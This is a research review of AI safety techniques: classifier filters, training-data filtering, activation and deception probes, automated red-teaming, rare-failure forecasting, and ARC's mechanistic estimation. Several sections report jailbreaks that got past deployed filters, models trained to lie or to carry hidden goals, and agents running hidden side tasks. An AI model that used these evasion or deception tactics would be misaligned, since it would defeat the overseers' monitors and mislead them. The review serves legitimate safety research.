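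The advantage is clearest when the right rule and a wrong one both fit the training data. Sam Marks and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier learned to detect gender. Training on more biographies of this kind would not have corrected the classifier, and testing on them would not have exposed the problem, because both rules give the right answer on every example.

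Marks and colleagues instead identified the concepts inside the network that the classifier relied on, and removed those related to gender. The edited classifier predicted professions accurately, even though they had never used biographies that broke the link between gender and profession. People who knew that gender was irrelevant supplied the missing information by judging concepts inside the network instead of labelling new examples.

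That experiment is now old, and this particular problem has easier solutions. A developer could collect some biographies of male nurses, delete names and pronouns, or ask a current language model to state the profession. But these options aren't always available. If every chest X-ray that shows pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one comes from another, a classifier can succeed by recognising the hospital, and collecting better data might require moving sick patients between hospitals.

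In 2025 Casademunt and colleagues extended the idea to language models. Training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. During training, they removed internal directions associated with unwanted concepts. The models still learned to write insecure code, but were up to ten times less misaligned than models trained on the same data in the ordinary way.

Supervision works least well on a model that passes every test while waiting for a real opportunity to do harm. Such a model is checking whether each opportunity is real, so its internal computation should still differ from a trustworthy model's. Orgad and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability.

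There is little evidence so far that researchers can detect such a model. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, teams looked for a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. Some found it by studying the model's internals, but methods that used only its behaviour could also work. Nanda and colleagues add that the training data given to the teams contained some obviously suspicious documents, so a few of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search.

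If choosing task by task is right, the crossover point depends less on model size than on how often the supervision is misleading, which a developer may not know. When Sonnet 4.5 scored 0%, its misbehaviour looked like a problem training had already solved. So it makes sense to try a more elaborate method occasionally even where a baseline seems to do better, at least on tasks where an unnoticed failure would be serious.

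### Where the camps disagree about the facts

Much of the dispute comes down to four questions that experiments could help to answer.

- Do cheap baselines level off? Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, while Nanda's team has repeatedly found simple methods more powerful than it expected. Measuring the same baseline on several generations of models would help, provided that the tests still work on models that recognise them.

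- Do asymptotic gains appear in trained networks? Theorems about debate assume ideal players, and ARC's plan assumes that a network's regularities have explanations that are not too expensive to find. Nanda and colleagues suspect that networks combine some legible structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and that researchers have made little progress on the tail. Gao hopes that patterns found in small models will make larger ones easier to understand.

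- Do guarantees cover what matters? The answer depends on how much of the danger passes through things that engineers can specify, such as software and power grids, and how much through conversation and persuasion.

- Does oversight survive optimisation? Training a model against a probe, a judge or an estimate from its weights invites reward hacking. Using the same measure only to choose between finished models applies less pressure. A commenter on Gao's essay thinks that a deeper understanding of networks may be harder to fool even under the same pressure, which researchers could test by training models against both kinds of method for equally long.

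## Do filters, red-teaming and probes stop improving?

Each time a cheap baseline improves or gets cheaper, methods with better theoretical scaling need more scale to overtake it. Researchers have now measured the baselines' costs fairly well, but the evidence on how their effectiveness changes with scale is patchier and differs between filters, probes and red-teaming.

### Filters on deployed models

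The best-documented filters are the ones Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the model's reply as it appears and can cut it off partway. A language model writes the classifiers' training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden topics, so developers can cover a new danger by editing the list.

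Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets round the safeguards on most harmful questions in a field. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours of trying to break the prototype, but it refused many more harmless requests than later versions. A separate, more practical version, trained to block questions about chemical weapons, refused over 95% of attacks held back from its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. This version raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

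A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported attacks that got past this design by disguising the request or the reply so that neither looked harmful alone. They switched to an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the prompt. Red-teamers found fewer ways past it, but it used 50% more compute. The team then added a smaller classifier to screen all traffic first and send only about 10% to the exchange classifier. In the production version, a linear probe on the guarded model's own activations does this screening and sends on about 5.5%. On a mid-sized model, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

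The table gives the results for all four systems. An attack counts as "serious" if it got the system to answer more than five of the target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Running cost (first design = 100) | Serious attacks found | Red-team queries | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
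| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production version costs about a twenty-ninth as much as the first design. If the first design still added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the production version would add less than 1%. The improvement in false refusals is smaller than the published comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the old system had a rate of only 0.073%.

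It is harder to tell how much stronger the filters became. Serious attacks per query fell by nearly three quarters, but the production figure is based on a single attack. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty terms. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

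Attackers' disguises also make the model perform worse, because it has to work through them too. One disguise cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. Since the size of the drop varies so much, someone may yet find a disguise that barely lowers performance.

### Filtering the training data

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't rely on these filters, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) instead removed text related to biological threats from the training data. The filter first checked each document against a list of terms, and kept the more than 90% of documents that contained too few of them to need a further check. A small classifier then checked the rest, except in the strictest version, which removed them all without a further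 check. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of it, over ten times more than models protected by the best methods applied after training could resist. That is only about 0.06% as much text as the original training used, and each attempt took about 17 hours on two graphics chips. O'Brien and colleagues agree that this is not much in absolute terms. They expect getting good material to be the bigger obstacle for an attacker, since the fairly harmless research datasets and tests they drew on cost over $200,000 to make.

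The filtered models could still use a passage in the prompt that contained the answer, so a search tool might undo much of the benefit of filtering. *Circuit breaking*, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on a forbidden topic, helped prevent this. No combination of defences held when the attackers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering can remove harmful tendencies, such as abusive language, that don't depend on a small body of precise facts.

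These models were all the same size, so they can't show a trend. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At the largest size, an ordinary model would need about 30 times less compute to predict medical text as badly as a model trained with whole documents removed, and over 7,000 times less to do as badly as one trained with individual tokens removed. Both ratios grew with model size.

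Larger filtered models, however, needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training compute, to relearn the missing knowledge. A leading method for removing knowledge after training lost effectiveness even faster as models grew, so the filter's lead over it widened. At 1.8 billion parameters, models treated with that method relearned medicine from a thirteenth as much text as models trained with token removal.

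Models of that size are tiny by current standards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. If a filter misses 1% of a billion dangerous tokens, ten million remain, and a large model might learn a lot from them even if a small one learns little.

### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

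In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with Gemini models prompted to do the same. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but they were weak on inputs unlike their training data, which consisted of short prompts and some conversations. The table shows the share of attacks that each classifier missed.

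| Classifier | Very long prompts | Conversations that turn malicious | Attacks rewritten by an AI | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 99% | 63% | 48% | 6.2% |
| Rolling-window probe | 3% | 26% | 42% | 2.6% |
| Probe trained on long prompts | 1% | 29% | 36% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6% | 14% | 21% | 2.0% |

The 99% arises because the linear probe averages its scores over every token, so a short malicious request barely changes the result when it sits among several hundred thousand tokens of ordinary code. The rolling-window probe scores ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest score, but this makes longer prompts more likely to trigger a false alarm. One design that kept only the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times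 as expensive.

The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a probe that misses 42% of rewritten attacks can still have an overall error of 2.6%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Using the probe to classify the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the uncertain ones gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

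Probe designs can probably still be improved. The team used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs. This closed about half the gap between a standard probe and the best performance the team thought possible. Another way to handle unfamiliar inputs is to describe each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), this raised a probe's AUROC on a new set of maths problems from 63.0 to 75.3. AUROC is the percentage of the time a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50.

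Probes may also work better on larger models. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that spam probes mostly transferred better to new data on larger Qwen-3 models, though they did better on the 1.7-billion-parameter model than on the 4-billion-parameter one.

### The cost of validating a deception probe

A person can tell whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack by reading it. Deception is harder to label, because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and honest from another. One argument against deception probes is that developers can build them without understanding the model, but need that understanding to check that they work. If testers instruct a model to lie, the probe may learn to recognise the instruction. If they train a model to lie, it may come to believe the falsehood, or repeat it without believing anything either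 way. Testers also need probe scores from many honest models to know which scores are suspicious.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough by themselves. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines seven families of models that others had trained to lie and finds little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. The researchers also found a calibration error in the code for a well-known probe. Correcting it cut the share of lies the probe caught from at least 96% to 73%, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

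Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models of their own and confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt had asked for the lie. On the 13 models trained to lie, the median accuracy of probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The improvement on prompted lies would have given a developer false confidence. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but the team had selected models whose reasoning showed they were lying.

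Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) published a strong reply four months later in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether a statement contradicted something established earlier in the text. Their strongest probe was a small neural network that combined information from many layers and tokens. They tested it on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside an ordinary one. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and probed the activations at the answer. The probe reached 98.7 AUROC, against 97.7 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions without its reasoning. Performance improved with more training data and larger underlying models.

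They also returned to the hidden-goal setting where Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective. Two models denied having the same goal, and only one of them was lying. With the reasoning removed, the probe caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

This is good evidence that the earlier failure came from the probes and their training data, and that internal signals can reveal lies that the text can't. But validating probes is still difficult. Hollinsworth and colleagues knew which denials were lies because they knew how the models had been trained, whereas a developer whose model acquired a goal by accident wouldn't have that information. Also, only 5.5% of their training transcripts contain reasoning, and nearly all the transcripts come from artificial settings.

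### How failures found grow with effort

Whether red-teaming appears to keep improving depends on what the tester counts. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker whose success rate kept rising as it sent more queries to its target. An attacker that could learn from each reply did better than one making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the budget.

*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) counted the kinds of attack as well as the number of successful attacks. An automated search found four kinds in the first 20% of its largest budget. The remaining 80% raised the number of successful attacks from 10 to 54 but added no new kind. A tester who plotted only the number of successes would have seen steady progress. The plateau in kinds might be specific to this search method, and a different method could find more.

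### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

If a test of 1,000 queries finds no failures, the 3/N rule limits the failure rate to about 3 in 1,000, which is little help to a company that expects a billion queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same queries by estimating each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that fails once in 10,000 replies would almost always pass an ordinary test, but here it counts as a warning.

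Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k).

Jones and colleagues fit C and k to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the line to larger n. Suppose Q is 1 in 100 million at n = 100 and 1 in 10,000 at n = 1,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in n, as the relation predicts, Q will be 1 in 100 at n = 10,000 and 1 in 10 at n = 100,000. A developer could therefore see no failures in the test and still expect the behaviour in deployment.

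The experiments used Claude models from 2024, which are now outdated, and extrapolated by a factor of up to 1,000. One set of forecasts estimated the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries asking for dangerous chemical or biological information, and 72% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, that share was 86%. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Most of those misses were for very small probabilities. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

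Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This assumption fails when attackers adapt or users find new applications. The method also needs near misses, meaning test queries that come close to triggering the bad behavior. Hilton's model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032 might produce none, and the fitted line would then wrongly predict that the model is safe, with no sign of the error.

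Later work has extended the approach, but mostly extrapolates over shorter ranges. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to forecast the worst case in the other 70%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model to make forecasts from small samples more accurate. Forecasting is still needed because simulating deployment doesn't remove the sampling limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's simulation of deployment traffic loses resolution when events are rare enough.

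### Where the curves flatten

The clearest plateaus are in individual ingredients of a method. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe for weapons-related content stopped improving after about a quarter of the training data, although reading more layers still helped. The automated search also ran out of new kinds of attack. Deception probes were still improving at the largest amount of data tested, and training-data filters were still improving with model size at 1.8 billion parameters. The cost of running deployed filters was still falling steeply in January 2026, but there is too little evidence to tell whether their strength has levelled off.

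*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the kind of measurement that could settle such questions. It measures how much defensive training small spam classifiers of different sizes need to meet a preset target, that attacks succeed no more than 10% of the time. The compute needed for this training fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, but the number of training rounds also changed with size. Among the four smallest models, which had the same number of rounds, the percentage still fell with size, but the estimate of how fast was very imprecise.

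The same test for deployed filters would keep the false-refusal rate and the red-team budget fixed over several generations of models. It would be expensive because serious attacks are rare. At the production version's rate of 5 per million queries, finding 20 would take 4 million queries, twenty times as many as Anthropic's test, and would estimate the rate only to within a factor of about 1.6. A filter ten times stronger would need ten times as many queries, so it will take longer to detect a plateau as filters improve.

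## Can reading the weights beat running the model?

In May 2026 ARC published the clearest measurements of where mechanistic estimation, which works from a network's weights, beats sampling, which runs the network. On wide, shallow networks with random weights, its estimator's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of Monte Carlo sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. This advantage shrinks as networks get deeper, and sampling eventually becomes more accurate. The safety case needs a similar advantage on trained networks, which ARC has not yet shown.

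### The matching sampling principle

The full statement of the matching sampling principle concerns a network that takes a context c and a random input x. The task is to estimate its average output over x for a given c, and V is the variance of that output. ARC conjectures that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator, and every set of weights an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the weights themselves, that together match sampling. Given the weights, the explanation and c, the estimator uses about as much computing as N runs, and for every N

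average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ (average over c of V) / N.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" beyond its rule against extrapolating from checked inputs.

Adding a context prevents the explanation from simply stating the average output, as it could if the network took only x. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, each with its own average. An explanation of the permitted length can't list them all, so it has to describe how the network works.

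To show why such an estimator might exist, ARC imagines a circuit that reads 100 bits but whose output depends only on the first ten, in no particular pattern. Given an explanation that includes the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, an estimator has only 1,024 cases to consider. With 1,024 runs, it can check them all and get the average exactly. Sampling with 1,024 runs would repeat some cases and miss others, for a squared error of about 0.00024. With 512 runs, the estimator can check half the cases and use 0.5 as the average for the rest. Its squared error is then about 0.00012, only four times smaller than the 0.00049 for sampling. Under the principle, the estimator only has to match sampling, because some problems leave so little room for improvement. ARC expects a much bigger advantage on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

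The estimator needs no explanation for random weights because they contain no structure to point out. ARC therefore began with random problems, which it compares to the base case of a proof by induction. The first ones, covered in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, involved averages of a product of many simple random factors rather than neural networks. In one problem, each factor is 1 on one side of a random plane through the origin and 0 on the other, so the average is the share of space where every factor is 1. With 20 planes, this share is typically around one in a million, but its exact value depends on the angles between the planes.

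ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the parts most likely to affect the final answer. Up to logarithmic factors, it roughly matches or beats sampling on the planes problem and on counting the solutions of random logic formulas. It does less well on the permanent (a quantity related to the determinant) of a random matrix of zeros and ones.

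### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) moved on to neural networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) is one of the simplest kinds. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix of weights, then applies an activation function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The inputs are independent Gaussian (bell-curve) variables, and the weights are random too. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and estimates the average of each output over all inputs.

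*Cumulant propagation* does this by describing the distribution of values at each layer with a limited set of statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order and higher cumulants, which are all zero for a Gaussian, measure how far the distribution departs from one, for example through skew or three-way dependence.

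The calculation starts from the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance. Multiplication by a weight matrix is easy to handle because each new value is a weighted sum of old ones. The algorithm applies the matrix once to the means, twice to the covariances, three times to the third-order cumulants, and so on. If the incoming cumulants are exact, the outgoing ones are too.

The activation function is harder to handle. The algorithm first treats each unit's value as Gaussian, with the mean and variance it has tracked, and calculates how the function changes that distribution. For example, a value with mean 0 and variance 1 has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34 after a ReLU. A covariance of 0.1 between two such units falls to about 0.025, because each ReLU passes on a change only when its input is positive, which here is half the time. The algorithm then uses the higher cumulants to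 correct for the ways the values are not Gaussian. It repeats both steps for every layer and reads off the means at the end, without running the network.

This works because each unit in a wide network adds up many small contributions, and such sums are nearly Gaussian. The method is exact with one hidden layer. With more layers, its error comes mainly from the cumulants it leaves out, so tracking higher orders reduces the error but takes more compute. In the table, n is the network's width and L is the number of hidden layers. The last two rows store the highest-order cumulants in compressed form, which Wu and colleagues call the factorised version.

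| Highest order | What the algorithm tracks | Squared error shrinks as | Operations grow as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means and the average variance | 1/n | n²L |
| 2 | Means and all covariances | 1/n² | n³L |
| 3 | Also third-order cumulants | 1/n³ | n³L² |
| 4 | Also fourth-order cumulants | 1/n⁴ | n⁴L² |

The third order costs no more than the second as the width grows, which is where much of the advantage comes from.

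In a network of width n, the covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n, so approximating it roughly adds little error when the network is wide. A unit's own variance doesn't shrink with n, so a rough approximation there makes the estimate inaccurate. ARC therefore handles such terms separately, and at odd orders it also tracks one number that summarises the next order up. When it removed these two adjustments, the error stopped falling with width and the method could no longer compete with sampling. ARC had introduced cumulant propagation in 2022, but according to its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it found these details only after it made beating random sampling its goal, so comparing the method with sampling improved the method itself.

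### What the theorem promises

Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε² on a network of fixed depth and width n. Wu and colleagues prove that the factorised algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², which makes it faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n. For larger error targets, they prove only that it matches sampling up to a constant factor.

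The proof has several other conditions. The weights are independent Gaussian variables, and the guarantee is for the average over random networks, so results on individual networks can be worse. The activation functions are polynomials, which ReLU is not, although the team expects the proof to extend to other functions. Both methods use schoolbook matrix multiplication, since a faster algorithm such as Strassen's would change both running times. The error target must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

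That last condition matters because a budget can be too large as well as too small for cumulant propagation. On a given network, each order produces one estimate with a fixed error, whereas sampling becomes more accurate with more runs. Once sampling is as accurate, the only way to try to improve the cumulant estimate is to track a higher order, which can make it worse on a narrow network. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can continue to match sampling's accuracy as the budget grows on a network of fixed width.

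### Where the crossing lies

The team tested widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers to find out how wide a network has to be before the method beats sampling. They established the true averages with about 17 billion runs of each network, far more than the compute budget of any tested method allowed. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised versions had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, cumulant propagation fell behind sampling once it reached the fourth order. Results for two other activation functions, GELU and tanh, were similar. The method did badly on narrow networks, especially deep ones.

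The team also tried a stronger baseline, quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It beat plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, which would narrow the lead at four layers but is too small to erase the lead at two layers.

Depth hurts because errors build up from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error at order K is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, and their measurements at width 256 roughly follow this pattern. Sampling's error doesn't grow with depth at all. By the operation counts in the table, the compute for a third-order estimate would pay for a number of runs proportional to nL, so sampling would have a squared error proportional to 1/(nL). Dividing that by (L/n)³ gives a lead proportional to

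n² / L⁴.

Doubling the depth therefore cuts the lead by a factor of 16, and restoring the lead takes a network four times as wide. At fourth order the lead is proportional to n²/L⁵, so doubling the depth cuts it by a factor of 32. This fits the measurements reasonably well, since a lead of 1,000 at two layers falls to between 10 and 100 at four layers, and the fourth-order lead is gone at eight.

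If the fourth-order crossing at width 256 is near eight layers, then by the same formula a network would have to be about 128,000 units wide for the crossing to reach 96 layers. This is a long way to extrapolate an unproved formula, and a better algorithm could change the estimate completely. The team believes that a method whose error doesn't grow with depth is possible, but has left finding it to future work.

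All these comparisons count arithmetic operations, and cumulant propagation does less well when measured by running time. On Nvidia B200 chips, it still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but its relative performance was generally worse than the operation counts suggest. ARC says that cumulant propagation often does worse than sampling on this measure. ARC's programs spend most of their time on a small share of the operations, in slow Python code. They also repeat work that the published counts leave out. Cumulants are symmetric, so a good program would calculate each distinct value only once. At fourth order, the main multiplication steps of the basic version would then need about a sixth of the operations that the present program performs. The team expects better programming to close most of the gap. That is plausible, given how far programming moved the crossover point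 for Strassen's method, but until someone does it, sampling will often be the better choice for a developer with a deadline.

### A contest between the two approaches

In 2026 ARC opened the problem to everyone in a contest run by AIcrowd, with $150,000 in prizes over its two main phases. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, within a fixed number of operations. In both phases, the limit allowed about 65,000 plain runs of each network.

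The contest's rounds used network sizes on both sides of the crossover point. In a warm-up round at width 256 with eight hidden layers, the best entries appear to have been variants of the third-order algorithm that used small learned networks to refine its estimates. Phase 1 kept the width but raised the depth to 32 layers, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For Phase 2, which closed in October, the organisers chose width 1,024 and depth 16 to make cumulant methods more competitive.

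One entrant, the security engineer jamesrahenry, measured where sampling overtakes the formulas on a grid of widths and depths. The crossover came at about 24 layers when the width was 64, and beyond 48 layers when it was 1,024. The two methods were almost exactly tied on Phase 1's networks, which had a width of 256 and a depth of 32. Quadrupling the width from 64 to 256 therefore moved the crossover by only about eight layers. These are one person's measurements with one set of formulas, but they are consistent with Wu and colleagues' conclusion that width has to grow much faster than depth.

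The formulas had a limit that better tuning couldn't remove. As jamesrahenry reports, one team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the true value, which it knew because it had built the test. Even this version would have finished only about fifth in Phase 1. Meanwhile, several teams improved the baseline by sampling from a set of 66,048 directions spaced as evenly as possible, and others by using less compute on units that were almost always on or off. AI agents ran most of the experiments in the later published write-ups, so this kind of work is getting easier for both approaches.

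Combining the two approaches may work better than using either alone. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that added 75% of an estimate from covariance propagation to 25% of one from sampling. If the two methods' errors are unrelated and sampling has three times the squared error, the mixture's squared error is 0.75² + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75 times that of covariance propagation, a reduction of a quarter. The entry scored 24.85% better than its baseline on 100 public test networks. Near the crossover point, a developer may therefore be able to use both methods, because an estimator that only matches sampling can still improve it.

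### Rare events

How the methods compare as events get rarer matters more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if a value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of an event. They varied this probability by trying many random networks with four hidden layers of width 256. The third-order algorithm used about as many operations as N = 5,695 runs of the network.

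Once an event is rarer than 1 in 5,695, plain sampling does worse than always answering zero. The sample usually contains no such event, but when it contains one, the estimate is far too high. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30%. Sampling would need about 6 million runs to match that, more than 1,000 times the compute. Cumulant propagation beat every baseline in the test until the probability fell to about 1 in 57 million. For rarer events, no method did much better than answering zero.

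Two of the baselines made better use of samples. One estimated the mean and variance of the value just before the threshold and assumed a Gaussian tail. The other also estimated the skew and came second to cumulant propagation. This shows that much of the advantage comes from knowing the shape of the tail, and that estimating the shape from the weights is more accurate than estimating it from samples with the same compute.

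A serious omission is *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and a new input distribution makes each input that causes it 1,000 times more likely. In 100,000 runs, the event now occurs about 100 times, when it probably wouldn't have occurred at all under the original distribution. Counting each occurrence as a thousandth gives the original probability to within about 10%. Finding such a distribution is difficult because it requires a search for inputs that cause the event, like red-teaming, but one that covers all the ways the event can happen.

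Two search methods, both forms of importance sampling, performed best in Hilton's 2024 experiments with Gabriel Wu. The language models had one to four transformer layers and about a million parameters in all. The inputs were independently chosen random tokens, and the rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. Both methods used gradients to find which input tokens made the event more likely. One sampled those tokens more often, and the other moved step by step through the space of inputs.

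The best method based on the models' internals ranked between these and plain sampling. It ran the model on ordinary samples, split each final activation into two parts, and paired every first part with every second part. With 10,000 samples, this gives 100 million artificial samples, and a sorting trick avoids checking each one. The method relies on the two parts being roughly independent.

The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to. The 2024 method used only the last layer and still needed samples, so it was a weak test of what can be learned from the weights. Cumulant propagation uses every layer, but it has beaten only plain sampling and the two forms of extrapolation. Whether it would also beat importance sampling on random MLPs is an open question that would take fairly little work to answer. Importance sampling fails if the search finds no input anywhere near the event.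 Hilton gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when a cryptographic function of its input begins with a long string of zeros. Nobody can efficiently find such an input, even though anyone can compute the function.

### From random to trained networks

A developer who can estimate average loss with a formula can train a network to reduce that estimate without drawing samples. Wu and colleagues tried this by *distillation*, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher was a random MLP of width 16, the students had a hidden width of 8, and all had four hidden layers. They trained one student with second-order cumulant propagation and another in the ordinary way on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about as many operations per step. After 256 steps both students had learned something, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

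The result is unsurprising at these widths, where the method has little or no advantage. But an estimator could train the student less well than sampling even if its error were smaller at every step. The error in a random batch changes direction from step to step, so much of it cancels out over training, while a formula's error tends to point the same way each time and can accumulate. The guarantees also apply only to random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as it starts to learn.

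Trained networks break cumulant propagation's assumption that low-order statistics contain nearly everything that matters. For example, training could arrange ten units that each output +1 or −1 so that their product is always +1. Any nine of them can still be independent, in which case all their joint cumulants below the tenth order are zero, and an algorithm that tracks three or four orders will treat the units as unrelated. A layer of 256 units has more than 10¹⁷ possible groups of ten, so the algorithm cannot check them all and would need an explanation that identifies which group to track.

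ARC hopes to build that explanation up during training, updating it slightly at every step. If random networks are the base case, this update would be the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder. One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that methods for random networks would apply. ARC doubts that the idea works in this form.

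The closest thing to a result so far is for an MLP with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. In 2025 ARC reported that it knew which statistics the explanation should contain and believed it could learn them alongside training. It did not yet have an efficient way to combine them into an estimate, except when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. ARC also thought the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice. Other researchers have trained small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits by propagating means and covariances. This shows that such training is possible, but not that it beats sampling.

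Progress on trained networks since May 2026 has consisted mostly of clearer plans. *Returning to ARC* uses a simple experiment to show how much work remains. GPT-5.6 solves a high share of randomly generated maths problems. Anyone can measure that share by running the model, but nobody can predict it from the weights.

Real inputs add another problem, since no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. ARC accepts that an estimator would have to learn some things from samples, such as how often people ask for help with homework. It considers this safe because nothing has shaped those questions to look good to the model's testers, as training may have shaped the model. The estimator would still have to analyze the model itself from its weights. ARC has spent very little time on this part of the plan.

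### What would settle the matter

A convincing result would come from a small network in which training has changed every layer. Software would build the explanation during training, using no more compute than the training itself. It would then estimate the probabilities of several rare events that had not been specified in advance, and testers would check the estimates against billions of runs. The baselines would have to include importance sampling, with as much tuning as the estimator. The estimator would also have to keep beating the baselines as training continued, because one that works only near the start works only for networks that are still close to random.

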